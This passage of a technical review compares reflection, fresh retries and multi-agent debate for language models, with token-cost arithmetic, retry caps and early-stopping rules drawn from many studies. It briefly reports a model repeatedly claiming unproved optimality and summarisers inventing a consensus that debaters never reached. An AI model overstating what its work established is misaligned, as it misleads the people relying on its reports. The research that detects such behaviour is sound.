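
Reflection has its strongest results on tasks where the evaluator can identify the error. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to write programs for 81 optimisation problems, using a prescribed method for each. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, read the code to check that it followed the method. After a failure, the model either started again from the original task or reflected. To reflect, the same model read the failed program, its output and the judge's reasons in a separate call, then wrote advice. It was given both the old program and the advice for its next attempt.

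Of 119 failed first attempts, one reflective retry fixed 94, while one fresh attempt fixed 67. With up to ten attempts in total, the gap was much smaller, with reflective retries fixing 117 and fresh attempts fixing 110.

Reflection worked best when the judge had named a defect. After the judge rejected a program for breaking the rules of the method, the next reflective attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a program followed the method but its solution wasn't good enough, the feedback was only that it had missed the target, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases (39%). Fresh attempts also succeeded 39% of the time, though after a different mix of failures.

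One problem was to cut a set of pieces from as few lengths of stock as possible. Claude Sonnet 5's program found the true minimum, 87, but labelled it optimal without proving that no better solution existed. The judge explained the gap, and the reflective retry added the missing check and passed. When the same model started afresh each time, it made the same unproved claim in all ten attempts.

Restarts are of little use against such a consistent mistake, but one model, Claude Sonnet 5, made 92 of the 96 unproved claims in the study. If the judge had accepted those claims, reflection's lead after one retry would have fallen from 27 problems to 8.

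*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain that doesn't depend on one rule. A language model wrote a list of rules for steering a robot across a grid with a moving obstacle, and a program calculated whether the rules met a set of safety requirements. For each serious failure, the feedback gave the robot's position, the rule that had applied, the moves that rule allowed and the risk of each, but never the best move. In one case, a rule permitted only a downward step with a 15% risk of collision, and the model responded by excluding risky moves from that rule everywhere.

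On random grids that the model hadn't seen, its rules passed 91.3% of the time with feedback and 77.0% with independent restarts, with each method using about 56 calls. A single call with no retries reached 76.2%, so the restarts added almost nothing. On another benchmark, based on a Mars rover, feedback and restarts both reached 100%. The feedback method itself started from scratch six or eight times, revised each version for up to seven rounds and then chose among the results, which fits Olausson and colleagues' advice to start with variety.

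*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared repair from error messages with fresh attempts on 164 short programming problems, allowing up to five attempts per problem. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 76.8% with repair and 79.9% with fresh attempts. Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% to 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% to 86.0%), and the two methods tied for Qwen3 32B. The repairs ran at a temperature of zero, which makes replies as predictable as possible, while the fresh attempts ran at 0.8, so some of the difference may come from temperature rather than the error messages.

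Repair also used 11–54% fewer tokens, but it stopped once a program passed, while the fresh condition generated five programs for every problem. With the 70B model, repair used 112,000 tokens and fresh attempts used 231,000. If the fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success, they would have needed at most about 80,000, judging by how often the model's first attempt was right. By the same estimate, fresh attempts would have used fewer tokens than repair for all four models.

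Arimbur's results by type of error fit the pattern in DecompGym. The models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, which the error message identifies, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. Undefined names may be easier to fix anyway, so comparing against fresh attempts for each type of error would give stronger evidence.

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an agent revised its own written instructions after a failure. When it saw the failed question and the correct answer, 14 of its 27 revisions fixed that question, compared with about eight expected by chance. When it was told only that it was weak in a certain category, its revisions fixed 11.5% of the failures in that category and 22.0% of the others. There were only six such revisions, so the lower rate in the named category may be due to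 chance, but the vague warning did not direct repairs toward that category.

### Specific feedback or general advice

Good feedback often contains advice that would have helped before the failure. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested how much of the benefit of feedback came from information about the particular failure. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift or stack cubes. When a program failed, software assigned the failure to one of 14 types and looked up a few lines of advice, such as an instruction to grasp an object before lifting it. In most conditions, the model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. The table shows how many of the same 252 failures the model recovered from within five retries in each condition.

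| What the model saw on a retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Only the original task | 68.3% |
| Advice for its own type of failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different type of failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice for the task | 86.1% |
| A repeat of rules already in the prompt | 61.1% |
| The failed program and matching advice, with a request to edit the program | 21.4% |

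The advice helped a good deal, but it didn't have to match the failure. Most of the gain seems to have come from general guidance about the task. Matching may have added a small benefit, since the uncertainty in the comparison allows a difference of about five points either way.

There may be no need to wait for a failure before giving the fixed advice. When Aphale and Singh put it in the prompt from the beginning, success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, success reached 92.4%, compared with 89.6% when the advice was chosen after each failure. The difference after six attempts could be chance, and the prompt with early advice also used a different general instruction.

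The poor result for editing agrees with Verma's findings on anchoring, but the test doesn't isolate anchoring, because the editing prompt both showed the old program and asked the model to edit it. In an earlier run, a version of reflection that hid the old program and showed only the model's own critiques recovered 56.0%, compared with 70.6% for fresh attempts. So hiding the failed answer isn't enough if the critique is poor.

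Unsuitable advice can also make recovery less likely. One task required the robot to pick up a nut by its rim, but the standard advice after a failed grasp was to hold an object at its centre. The model recovered from 82.5% of failures with this advice and 97.5% without it.

None of the other studies here compares matched with mismatched advice in this way, so the case for specific feedback is incomplete. In DecompGym, the task instructions already included the rule about unproved claims, but one model broke it repeatedly. A more prominent reminder in the first prompt might have worked as well as the judge's explanation. Arya and colleagues' feedback is harder to replace with a reminder because it identifies which rule failed and where.

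*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) suggests another reason why looking back may appear to help. On bugs from real Python projects, the larger of two models was 14.1 percentage points more likely to change the code at all when shown a transcript of its failed attempt. Among retries that changed a relevant file, 56.1% succeeded without memory of the failure, 59.7% with the transcript and 60.6% with a written lesson. The transcript's 3.7-point advantage has a margin of error of more than 20 points, so it is unclear whether the transcript affects the quality of the repair.

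### Why the results differ

The table below lists the main comparisons. The sizes of the gains aren't comparable across studies, because some measure success over all tasks and others only over failures.

| Study | Model | Information about the failure | Result compared with fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B to 7B | Failed program and test results | 6.1, 4.3 and 1.0 points lower, by increasing size |
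| Luan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Failed answer and a generic request | 2.6 to 3.2 points lower, within chance |
| Arimbur | Four models, 8B to 70B | Failed program and error message | From 3.1 points lower to 3.6 higher |
| Cheng and colleagues | Twelve recent models | Failed program, advice and often a named defect | 27 more of 119 failures fixed after one retry |
| Arya and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Earlier rules and the exact points of failure | 14.3 points higher on random grids |
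| Aphale and Singh | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Short advice, with the failed program hidden | 17.1 points higher |

Model strength explains part of the pattern, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash is far stronger than the models in Verma's study and still gained nothing from generic reflection. Even a strong model apparently needs more specific feedback. Weak models may fail to use even precise test results, perhaps because seeing the old program leads them to write something similar. The 7B model in the robot study improved when it received short instructions and no old program.

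Useful feedback has a larger advantage when the model gets only one or two retries. With more retries, fresh attempts catch up if the model makes the mistake only some of the time, as they nearly did in DecompGym by the tenth attempt. They won't catch up if the model makes the same mistake every time.

### What carries over to debate

Anchoring is probably at least as strong in a debate, because several agents in the failed attempt gave the same wrong answer, each with an argument for it. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) found that wrong answers carried over from the previous round can lead agents away from correct reasoning, and that hiding the suspect messages improved results. But *Silent Dissent* found that hiding only some of the old messages can backfire.

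A blank restart has an extra weakness in debate, because one agent finding the right answer may not be enough. Suppose three agents each make a certain mistake 60% of the time, independently of one another, and the majority of their first answers prevails. A new debate will then repeat the mistake about 65% of the time. If each agent makes the mistake 90% of the time, the new debate will repeat it about 97% of the time. A split among the first answers in the failed debate suggests that the agents make the mistake only some of the time, which is closer to the first case.

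Evaluators in debates are also less reliable than the tests used in most of these experiments. When an evaluator rejects a right answer, a blank restart gives the agents no help in finding it again. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful web tasks three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Debates on fixed questions should be steadier than tasks on live websites, but a restart could still lose a right answer. Seeing the old answer might help the agents return to it, or they might abandon it because of the evaluator's mistaken reasons. The other experiments started from failed attempts, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

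### Choosing what the agents should see

If the evaluator can name a specific error and is usually right, it is probably best to restart the debate with feedback about the error but without the failed answer or the old arguments. On the hill puzzle, the feedback could be that the climb and the descent take different amounts of time. On the socks-and-dishes problem, it could be that the total must include four quantities.

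If the evaluator can say only that the answer is wrong, a blank restart is the better default. A bare rejection gives the agents nothing to reflect on, and showing them the old answer may anchor them to it. When the agents all began with the same answer, one blank restart is a reasonable way to test whether they make the mistake consistently. If they give that answer again, a more informative evaluator or a source of outside evidence would help more than another restart.

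Reflection on the failed answer makes the most sense when a long program or proof is mostly correct, because starting again would discard a lot of good work. It also requires a strong model and a precise diagnosis. Advice that would suit nearly every question belongs in the first prompt, where it can prevent some failures without depending on the evaluator.

Hiding the failed answer is the least certain part of this rule. The evidence for it comes largely from small models, while the recent models in DecompGym did well when they could see their old programs. Hiding the answer may make little difference for the strongest current models. A direct test would send back debates that ended in agreement on a wrong answer, each in four ways: with no added information, with only a notice of failure, with the evaluator's reasons, and with both the reasons and the failed answer. It would also need some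 right answers that the evaluator had rejected, to measure how often each method replaces them with wrong ones.

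## What another attempt costs and when to stop

A retry runs the whole debate again, regardless of how much of the first attempt the agents see. Agents use most of the tokens reading each other's messages. Retries are concentrated on the questions that the agents are least likely to get right. Many systems save tokens by stopping as soon as the agents agree, at the risk of accepting a false consensus.

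### Counting the tokens in one debate

Suppose n agents debate for T rounds, the question is q tokens long and every message is o tokens long. Each agent reads the question in every round, which takes nTq tokens. From the second round on, each of the n agents also reads all n messages from the round before, including its own. That adds n²o tokens in each of T − 1 rounds. The agents also write nT messages, or nTo tokens. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* counts tokens in this way, and with messages of equal length its formula becomes:

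tokens = nTq + n²(T − 1)o + nTo

A debate among three agents over three rounds, with a 200-token question and 400-token messages, uses 12,600 tokens. The agents read 1,800 tokens of question and 7,200 tokens of messages, and they write 3,600 tokens. A judge that reads the question and the three final messages (1,400 tokens) and writes a 150-token verdict brings the total to 14,150.

Because of the squared term, token use grows faster than the number of agents. Six agents would use 39,600 tokens, more than three times as many as three agents, while a fourth round would add 5,400. The formula also assumes that agents see only the latest round. If every prompt keeps all the earlier messages, the three-round debate uses 16,200 tokens, and the difference grows with each further round.

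Long debates can use many more tokens for little gain in accuracy. In *HEDGE* (2026), which tested debate with an added memory, going from three rounds to twelve raised token use from 25,284 to 68,967 and accuracy from 56.1% to 58.3%. Each additional right answer took about two million extra tokens.

### The price of an additional right answer

If the judge rejects 20% of the answers and each rejected answer gets one retry, the system uses an average of 1.2 × 14,150, or 16,980, tokens per question. The retries account for 2,830 of these. At the error and repair rates used earlier to calculate when retries are worthwhile, they raise accuracy by 2.4 points, so each additional right answer takes about 118,000 extra tokens (2,830 / 0.024). The original debate, at 80% accuracy, uses 15,750 tokens per right answer.

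The 118,000 tokens cover only the retries. The judge must also evaluate every first answer to identify which ones to retry. Compared with a debate that has no judge, judging and retrying together add 4,380 tokens per question, or 182,500 for each additional right answer.

Feedback also adds to the cost of a retry. Including the judge's 150-token verdict in all nine prompts takes 1,350 tokens. Including the three rejected messages in all nine takes another 10,800, which nearly doubles the cost of the retry. Showing those messages only in the first round would take 3,600. Hiding the failed answers therefore saves money and reduces the risk of anchoring.

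### Setting a retry cap

The retry cap, R, is the largest number of attempts allowed on one question, including the first. If the judge rejected every attempt with the same probability r, the average number of attempts would be:

1 + r + r² + … + r^(R − 1) = (1 − r^R) / (1 − r)

When r is 0.2, the average is 1.2 attempts with a cap of two and 1.24 with a cap of three, and it never exceeds 1.25 however high the cap is. Raising the cap would then add almost nothing to the average number of attempts.

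Assuming that the judge rejects 20% of answers on every attempt is too optimistic, because the questions that reach a second attempt are harder than average. In the earlier example, the judge sends back 200 of 1,000 answers, and 96 of those 200 are still wrong after the retry. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it would reject 68 of the 200 new answers (34%) rather than 40. If the agents mostly repeat their old answers and the judge repeats its old verdicts, it could reject more than 150.

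The table gives mean tokens per question in two cases. In the first, the odds of rejection are constant. In the second, the judge rejects every answer to 100 of the 1,000 questions and one in nine answers to the rest. In both cases it rejects 20% of first attempts.

| Retry cap | Same odds on every attempt | 100 questions always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,980 | 16,980 |
| 3 | 17,546 | 18,552 |
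| 5 | 17,682 | 21,402 |

With a cap of five, the 100 hopeless questions use a third of all the tokens. With no cap, they would never stop.

A second retry can still be worthwhile. If the repair rates stayed the same, retrying the 68 rejected answers would gain about 16 right answers at roughly 61,000 tokens each. That is fewer tokens per gained answer than in the first retry, because a larger share of the rejected answers are now wrong. But if the chance of repair falls from 30% to 10% on questions that have already failed twice, the gain is only about four answers, at 229,000 tokens each. Repeated retries tend to gain less each time, so it makes sense to measure the repair rate separately for each attempt and set the cap where each gained answer takes too many tokens.

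### Calls, money and waiting time

Each attempt in the example takes ten calls, nine by the debaters and one by the judge, so if one debate in five is retried once, the mean rises to twelve. But the number of calls is only a rough guide to token use. Extended Reflection, for instance, made more calls than the default debate but used fewer tokens. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, six separate answers to a grade-school maths problem used 44–52% of the tokens of a two-round debate among three agents, which also takes six calls.

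Token counts aren't a perfect guide to cost either, because a token a model writes usually costs more than one it reads. The agents and judge in the example read 10,400 tokens and write 3,750. If written tokens cost five times as much, they make up 64% of the bill despite being about a quarter of the tokens. Shorter messages save on both writing and reading, since the other agents have less to read. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) found that pruning the debate saved little by itself, so it also cut the agents' messages short in the first two rounds.

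How much more debate seems to use than independent sampling can depend on what is measured. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with nine separate answers from the same model, across 23 small models. In debate, the models generated only 1.06 times as many tokens, but the total was 3.42 times as high when the tokens they read were also counted. Debate took 1.61 times as long.

*Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (2026) reports that each question cost about 3.3 cents and took about 71 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini. In the worked example, 200 retries gained 24 right answers. If each retry cost that much, an additional right answer would cost about 28 cents, not counting the first verdicts. That is trivial for a medical or legal question but probably too much for sorting millions of customer messages.

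The wait may matter more than the price. Agents can answer at the same time within a round, but rounds, verdicts and retries have to happen in sequence. If each attempt takes 71 seconds and one question in five is retried once, the average wait rises to only 85 seconds, but the people who asked the retried questions wait 142. Separate answers avoid this delay because, as *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out, a system with enough hardware can generate 16 of them at once.

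### Ending easy debates early

Since many questions don't need a debate, some systems begin with very few agents and add more only if those disagree. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, which answer separately. If their answers match, the system returns that answer; otherwise, the two models debate until they agree or run out of rounds.

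The system also ends the debate if the models keep their opposing answers, or swap them, for two rounds in a row. The models swapped answers on a question about the age of a phone, where one had answered 12 and the other 8. Each said it agreed with the other and adopted the other's answer, so they still disagreed. When a debate fails like this, five more agents vote. Two work from scratch and three read a summary of the debate. In the phone case, they chose 8, the right answer, by four votes to one.

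Over six tests, this system averaged 82.46% with 2,137 tokens per question. An ordinary debate among three copies of Qwen averaged 78.98% with 6,111 tokens, and one among three copies of Llama averaged 77.74% with 7,413. Some of the gain comes from mixing models. Replacing the mixed pair with copies of one model lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 86.30% to 82.77%.

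Most of the saving comes from the easy questions. The table shows where questions on MMLU ended.

| Where the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two answers matched | 80.12% | 92.16% | 980 |
| The two models debated and agreed | 14.31% | 64.29% | 5,695 |
| Five more agents voted | 5.57% | 62.20% | 6,736 |

When Liu and colleagues turned off the early stop, token use on MMLU doubled to 3,951 and accuracy barely changed, at 86.36%. This fits the earlier evidence that more debate rarely overturns an agreement.

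### Stopping on a score

Agreement is easy to detect when answers are single letters or numbers, but harder when they are long texts. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses a judge model to score, from 0 to 1, how closely the agents' positions align after each round. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a statistical rule from the 1940s, then determines whether the debate continues.

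To set up the rule, Morandi used 40 practice questions per test to estimate which scores were typical of debates that ended with the right answer and which were typical of debates that ended with a wrong one. After each round, the system calculates how many times more likely the new score is in the first kind of debate than in the second, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. With target error rates of 5%, the debate ends in consensus if the total reaches +2.94 and in "no consensus" if it reaches −2.94. Otherwise it continues, up to a maximum of eight rounds. In one of Morandi's simulations, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing.

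Morandi tested the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, on about 200 questions from each of two tests.

| Test and method | Accuracy | Calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, one vote without debate | 99.0% | 3 | 10.0 |
| Grade-school maths, five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 42.2 |
| Grade-school maths, sequential test | 97.0% | 4.06 | 12.1 |
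| MMLU, one vote without debate | 94.4% | 3 | 12.0 |
| MMLU, five rounds | 93.8% | 15 | 52.5 |
| MMLU, sequential test | 94.2% | 31.96 | 116.1 |

On the maths problems, the rule used 73% fewer calls than five rounds of debate, and the two-point drop in accuracy could be due to chance. On MMLU it more than doubled the calls, because 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round limit. The judge's average score there was 0.93 for debates that ended with the right answer and 0.95 for those that ended with a wrong one, so the scores did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A vote on the first answers was at least as accurate as the rule on both tests and used only three calls.

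The practice sets were also very small for estimating the scores for wrong debates. With accuracies this high, 40 questions would typically include two or three wrong debates on MMLU and at most one on the maths problems. Anyone using the rule should probably collect wrong debates until there are enough to compare, instead of stopping at a fixed number of questions.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stops debates when the results stop changing. The agents debate judgements, such as which of two answers is better. After each round, the method estimates how the agents' rate of correct judgements is distributed. It then measures the largest gap between this cumulative distribution and the previous round's, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The debates end when this gap stays below 0.05 for two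 rounds in a row.

Two comparisons require three rounds, so the rule cannot shorten a three-round debate. It also needs known answers to count the correct judgements, and it fits the distribution to many questions at once. It is therefore better suited to choosing the number of rounds in advance than to ending a single live debate.

Hu and colleagues report that stopping this way significantly reduces computation. Their debates were more accurate than a majority vote in nine of twelve comparisons on three tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained about four points on one test, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on another.

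A fixed limit on rounds may work as well as an adaptive stopping rule. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compared full-length debates, a cutoff after three rounds, and two rules that ended the debate based on the agents' answers. The three-round cutoff had the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens.

Choosing the final answer well may also matter more than choosing when to stop. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to do both for debates among Llama-3.1-8B agents. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 67.2% when the model did both, and 62.4% when it only chose when to stop and a majority vote picked the answer.

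### Agreement as a reason to stop

Any rule that stops on agreement also stops when the agents agree on a wrong answer. On MMLU, only 7.84% of the early agreements in Liu and colleagues' system were wrong, but so many questions ended in early agreement that these errors made up nearly half of the system's wrong answers. Rules that stop once answers are stable have the same weakness, because a group can also settle on a wrong answer.

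One alternative is to rely on a model's confidence. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) let one model answer alone and added others, one at a time, only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggested doubt. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition maths problems, this method scored 87.2% and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. Their ordinary debate scored 74.8% and used 11,800 tokens per problem, but it is a weak baseline because a single model scored 80.0%.

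Of the answers in which the model gave every word a probability of at least 99%, 14.5% were wrong. This method doesn't treat agreement as correctness, but it still accepts some confident errors.

Stopping early can save enough tokens to run an evaluator. In the worked example, a debate that ends after the first answers uses 1,800 tokens instead of 12,600. If half of the debates end there, the average is 7,200 tokens. That share is realistic for different models, since three of them started in agreement on 53% of questions in *From Debate to Decision*. Adding a 1,550-token verdict on every answer and a full retry for one in five raises the average to 11,580 tokens, which is still less than the original debate uses without an evaluator.

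But the evaluator has to be selective. Across the eight subjects in *From Debate to Decision*, the agents ended in false consensus on 14.1% of questions. The cut-off described earlier caught most of those, but it also flagged 31.9% of the correct agreements. Because correct agreements were far more common than false ones, about 1,095 of the 1,575 flagged answers were right.

Retrying all the flagged answers could lower accuracy. At the repair rates in the worked example, the retries would correct about 144 wrong answers and make about 164 right ones wrong. The flags are more useful for deciding which answers a person should read, or which to check more accurately before a retry.

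The rates also differ greatly from the average in some subjects. In law, the cut-off flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements and 95.9% of the right ones, so it sent nearly every agreed answer to a person. In maths, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong agreements and 0.6% of the right ones. A designer would need to check these rates on the kind of question the system will face.

### What to return when the cap is reached

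If the evaluator rejects every attempt the agents are allowed, the system still has to return something. Returning the last answer is simplest, but being last doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. In the worked example with a cap of two, the evaluator rejects both attempts on 68 of the 1,000 questions, and the last answer is right on only about ten of them.

That assumes the evaluator's mistakes on the two attempts are unrelated. If the agents give the same answers again and the evaluator makes the same mistakes, the share of twice-rejected answers that are right can be much higher, up to 45% in the example. Ozer and colleagues' evaluator kept rejecting the acceptable answer "women's interest magazines". Repeated rejection of an identical answer is therefore a good reason to check the evaluator.

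A vote across the attempts makes some use of the earlier debates. If three attempts at the concert problem end in 40, 38 and 40, the vote returns 40, which is right. On the socks and dishes problem, all three attempts might end in 120, and the vote would make that wrong answer appear strongly supported. The vote should count each attempt's final answer once, because agents within a debate influence each other. The system should also record that the evaluator rejected the winning answer.

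The remaining option is to admit failure. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, using summaries of simulated debates in a crisis-management committee. A model writing such a summary may invent a compromise that the agents never reached. In their system, the Active Provenance Gate, one model writes the summary and a stronger model checks whether the debate record supports each sentence. If the record supports less than 95% of the sentences, the first model gets a list of the unsupported ones and tries again.

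After three failed tries, the system publishes a "divergence report" that lists the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources. Masłowski and Chudziak chose three because summaries that still failed after two rounds of hints usually cycled without improving. In high-conflict debates, the rewriting raised the average share of supported sentences from 28.8% to 61.7%, but 75% of the summaries still failed. The threshold is strict for short texts, since one unsupported sentence fails a summary of fewer than 20 sentences.

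The researchers then showed 33 people the debate records, an ordinary summary and the system's report. In the critical scenario, where the committee was deadlocked, the system's report said there was no agreement, while the ordinary summary invented a compromise. The paper's abstract says over 75% of users preferred the explicit statement of failure; more exactly, 75.8% judged it more faithful to the evidence. Its average trust rating was 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the invented compromise, although 66.7% found the ordinary summaries more fluent and diplomatic.

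The participants were mostly students and graduates in technical fields, and they could read the debate records. People who see only the final output might find an invented agreement more convincing. Still, the study suggests that users sometimes prefer no answer to an unreliable one, at least when a wrong answer could be dangerous.

An admission of failure is most useful if somebody can act on it. Morandi describes a report that sets out the smallest claim in dispute, which agents took which side, what information might settle it and who should look at it next. After repeated rejections, including the candidate answers and the evaluator's reasons would also help a person tell whether the debaters or the evaluator went wrong. For low-stakes questions that nobody will review, returning the most common answer with a clear warning is probably better.

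## Testing the loop against other uses of the same budget

A loop of debates, verdicts and retries can raise accuracy and still be a poor use of tokens. In the worked example, judging and retrying took 4,380 extra tokens per question and produced 24 more right answers per 1,000 questions. The same tokens would have been enough to generate seven independent answers to every question, and a vote among more answers might have gained as much. To find out, a team has to compare the loop with simpler methods at the same token budget.

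### Four comparisons at a matched budget

| Method | How it works | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | One model answers many times independently, and the most common answer wins | The benefit of having more answers |
| Isolated self-correction | Each agent revises its own answer without seeing the others', and then the agents vote | The benefit of a second look |
| Debate without an evaluator | The agents debate, and their final answer stands | The benefit of discussion |
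| Evaluator without debate | The evaluator picks one of several independent answers | The benefit of checking |

If the loop only equals one of these methods, then whatever that method leaves out is adding nothing.

The budget can be measured in calls, tokens, dollars or seconds. Tokens are a fairer default than calls, because debate uses so many of them on reading. But *PACE* (2026) notes that two systems with the same token count can differ in price and waiting time, so recording all four makes sense.

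The test should also count how many answers each step changes from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, because two methods can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. A step that fixes 100 answers and breaks 100 leaves accuracy unchanged, as does a step that changes no answers, but the first needs a better evaluator and the second can be removed.

A fair test keeps the known answers, often called gold answers, out of the system until the run is over. Ozer and colleagues' evaluator had access to them, but an evaluator in ordinary use would not. Gold answers can also leak in through the settings. If a team chooses its judge's cut-off using the same questions it then scores, as happened with the Minority Sentinel classifier, it will probably overstate the gain.

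### What agents achieve by revising alone

*The Cost of Consensus* compared debate with isolated self-correction, using teams of ten copies of one small model over three rounds. The questions were arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting (MMLU-Hard). In debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning. In self-correction, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own last answer.

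In a third condition, the agents read reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated problems. Debate makes the prompt much longer and gives an agent something to react to, which could change its answer regardless of what the messages contain. This control keeps the long prompt but removes the relevant arguments, much as placebo feedback does for a retry.

| Test and model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasons |
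|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

By the paper's count, debate used 2.1–3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, and it was never more accurate in these six comparisons. For Qwen on arithmetic, debate also did worse than giving agents unrelated reasons. It is hard to argue from these results that the agents were learning much from each other. This doesn't make the relevant arguments useless, because sound reasoning about another problem may also help an agent by showing it a useful piece of arithmetic or the right way to lay out an answer.

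Comparing debate with a single short answer would have exaggerated its benefit. On GSM-Hard, one Qwen agent answering once scored 25.6% when asked to keep to four lines, 33 points below debate. It scored 43.5% with a prompt that allowed more space and asked it to check its work. On MMLU-Hard, the longer prompt brought one Qwen agent to 66.7% with 619 tokens, while the debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. Any test should include a well-prompted single call, because it uses so few tokens.

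The evidence that self-correction is more accurate than debate is weaker than the evidence that it uses fewer tokens. With Qwen, self-correction led by six points on MMLU-Hard, but that result comes from running the same 100 questions three times, and 14 of the 18 extra right answers came from one run. When the researchers raised the temperature, debate scored slightly higher (61.7% to 60.0%), a difference well within chance. For Qwen on these questions, it seems safest to conclude that the two methods were about equally accurate and that self-correction used around a third as many tokens.

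An output limit can also distort the result. With replies limited to 350 tokens, Ministral's debates trailed self-correction by 26.3 points on MMLU-Hard. By the last round, 82.2% of the debating agents' replies were unreadable, mostly because they hit the limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3.3 points.

### Changes that cancel out

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested a stronger model on many more questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, starting each time from the same first answers. When they received no information from their peers, the copies changed 37% of their answers to these disputed questions. The rate varies between models, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so a team has to measure it for its own agents.

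| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Self-reflection, then a vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers, then a vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning, then a vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading the peers' reasoning used 57% more tokens than self-reflection and gave the same group accuracy. It corrected 107 group answers that self-reflection got wrong, but missed another 107 that self-reflection got right. An evaluator that could tell these two sets apart would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Individual agents were also more accurate on the disputed questions after reading their peers' reasoning (45.9%, against 42.2% with self-reflection), so scoring only individuals would have made debate look better than self-reflection.

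This experiment leaves out unanimous wrong answers, the failure that most needs an evaluator. The second round covered only disputed questions, so none of the conditions could correct a unanimous error. The published totals imply that around 550 of the 3,852 unanimous first answers were wrong, which is nearly half of all the wrong first votes. A loop that checks unanimous answers might correct some of these.

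### A vote among independent answers

Self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent answers, is often the hardest method to beat. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a vote among nine answers raised accuracy at least as much as three agents debating for three rounds, which also takes nine calls. The debates still corrected mistakes, with mixed-model teams overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities and single-model teams overturning 42.9%.

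*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with self-consistency at six budgets between 6,000 and 32,000 tokens. Debate scored between 0.40 percentage points lower and 0.67 points higher, always within the margin of error. Both methods scored about 94%, so neither had much room to improve.

Some results favour debate. *MADIAVE* (2025), a system that infers unstated attributes of products from pictures and text, scored 87.91% with a debate of ten calls, while a vote among ten separate answers scored 86.69%. Both methods used ten calls, but they probably used different numbers of tokens. *PACE* cites another study in which debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro with comparable compute.

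Averages this close can hide larger differences on individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate only slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

### Debate as a source of answers to check

Debate may be more useful when something better than a vote picks the final answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, argue that two things have to go right. At least one agent must produce the right answer, and the final step must recognise it even if most agents disagree. They divide debate's gain over a vote on the first answers into three parts:

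gain = right answers recovered from a minority + right answers that no agent gave at first − right majorities lost

In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions. The debate recovered 16 right answers that only a minority of the agents had given at first, found two that none had given, and lost six that the first vote had right. This net gain of 12 answers raised accuracy from 72.3% to 76.3%.

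They also tested the final step, a vote with a judge model to break ties, without debate. They applied it to the answers saved after each round. The averages below cover four kinds of team on five tests.

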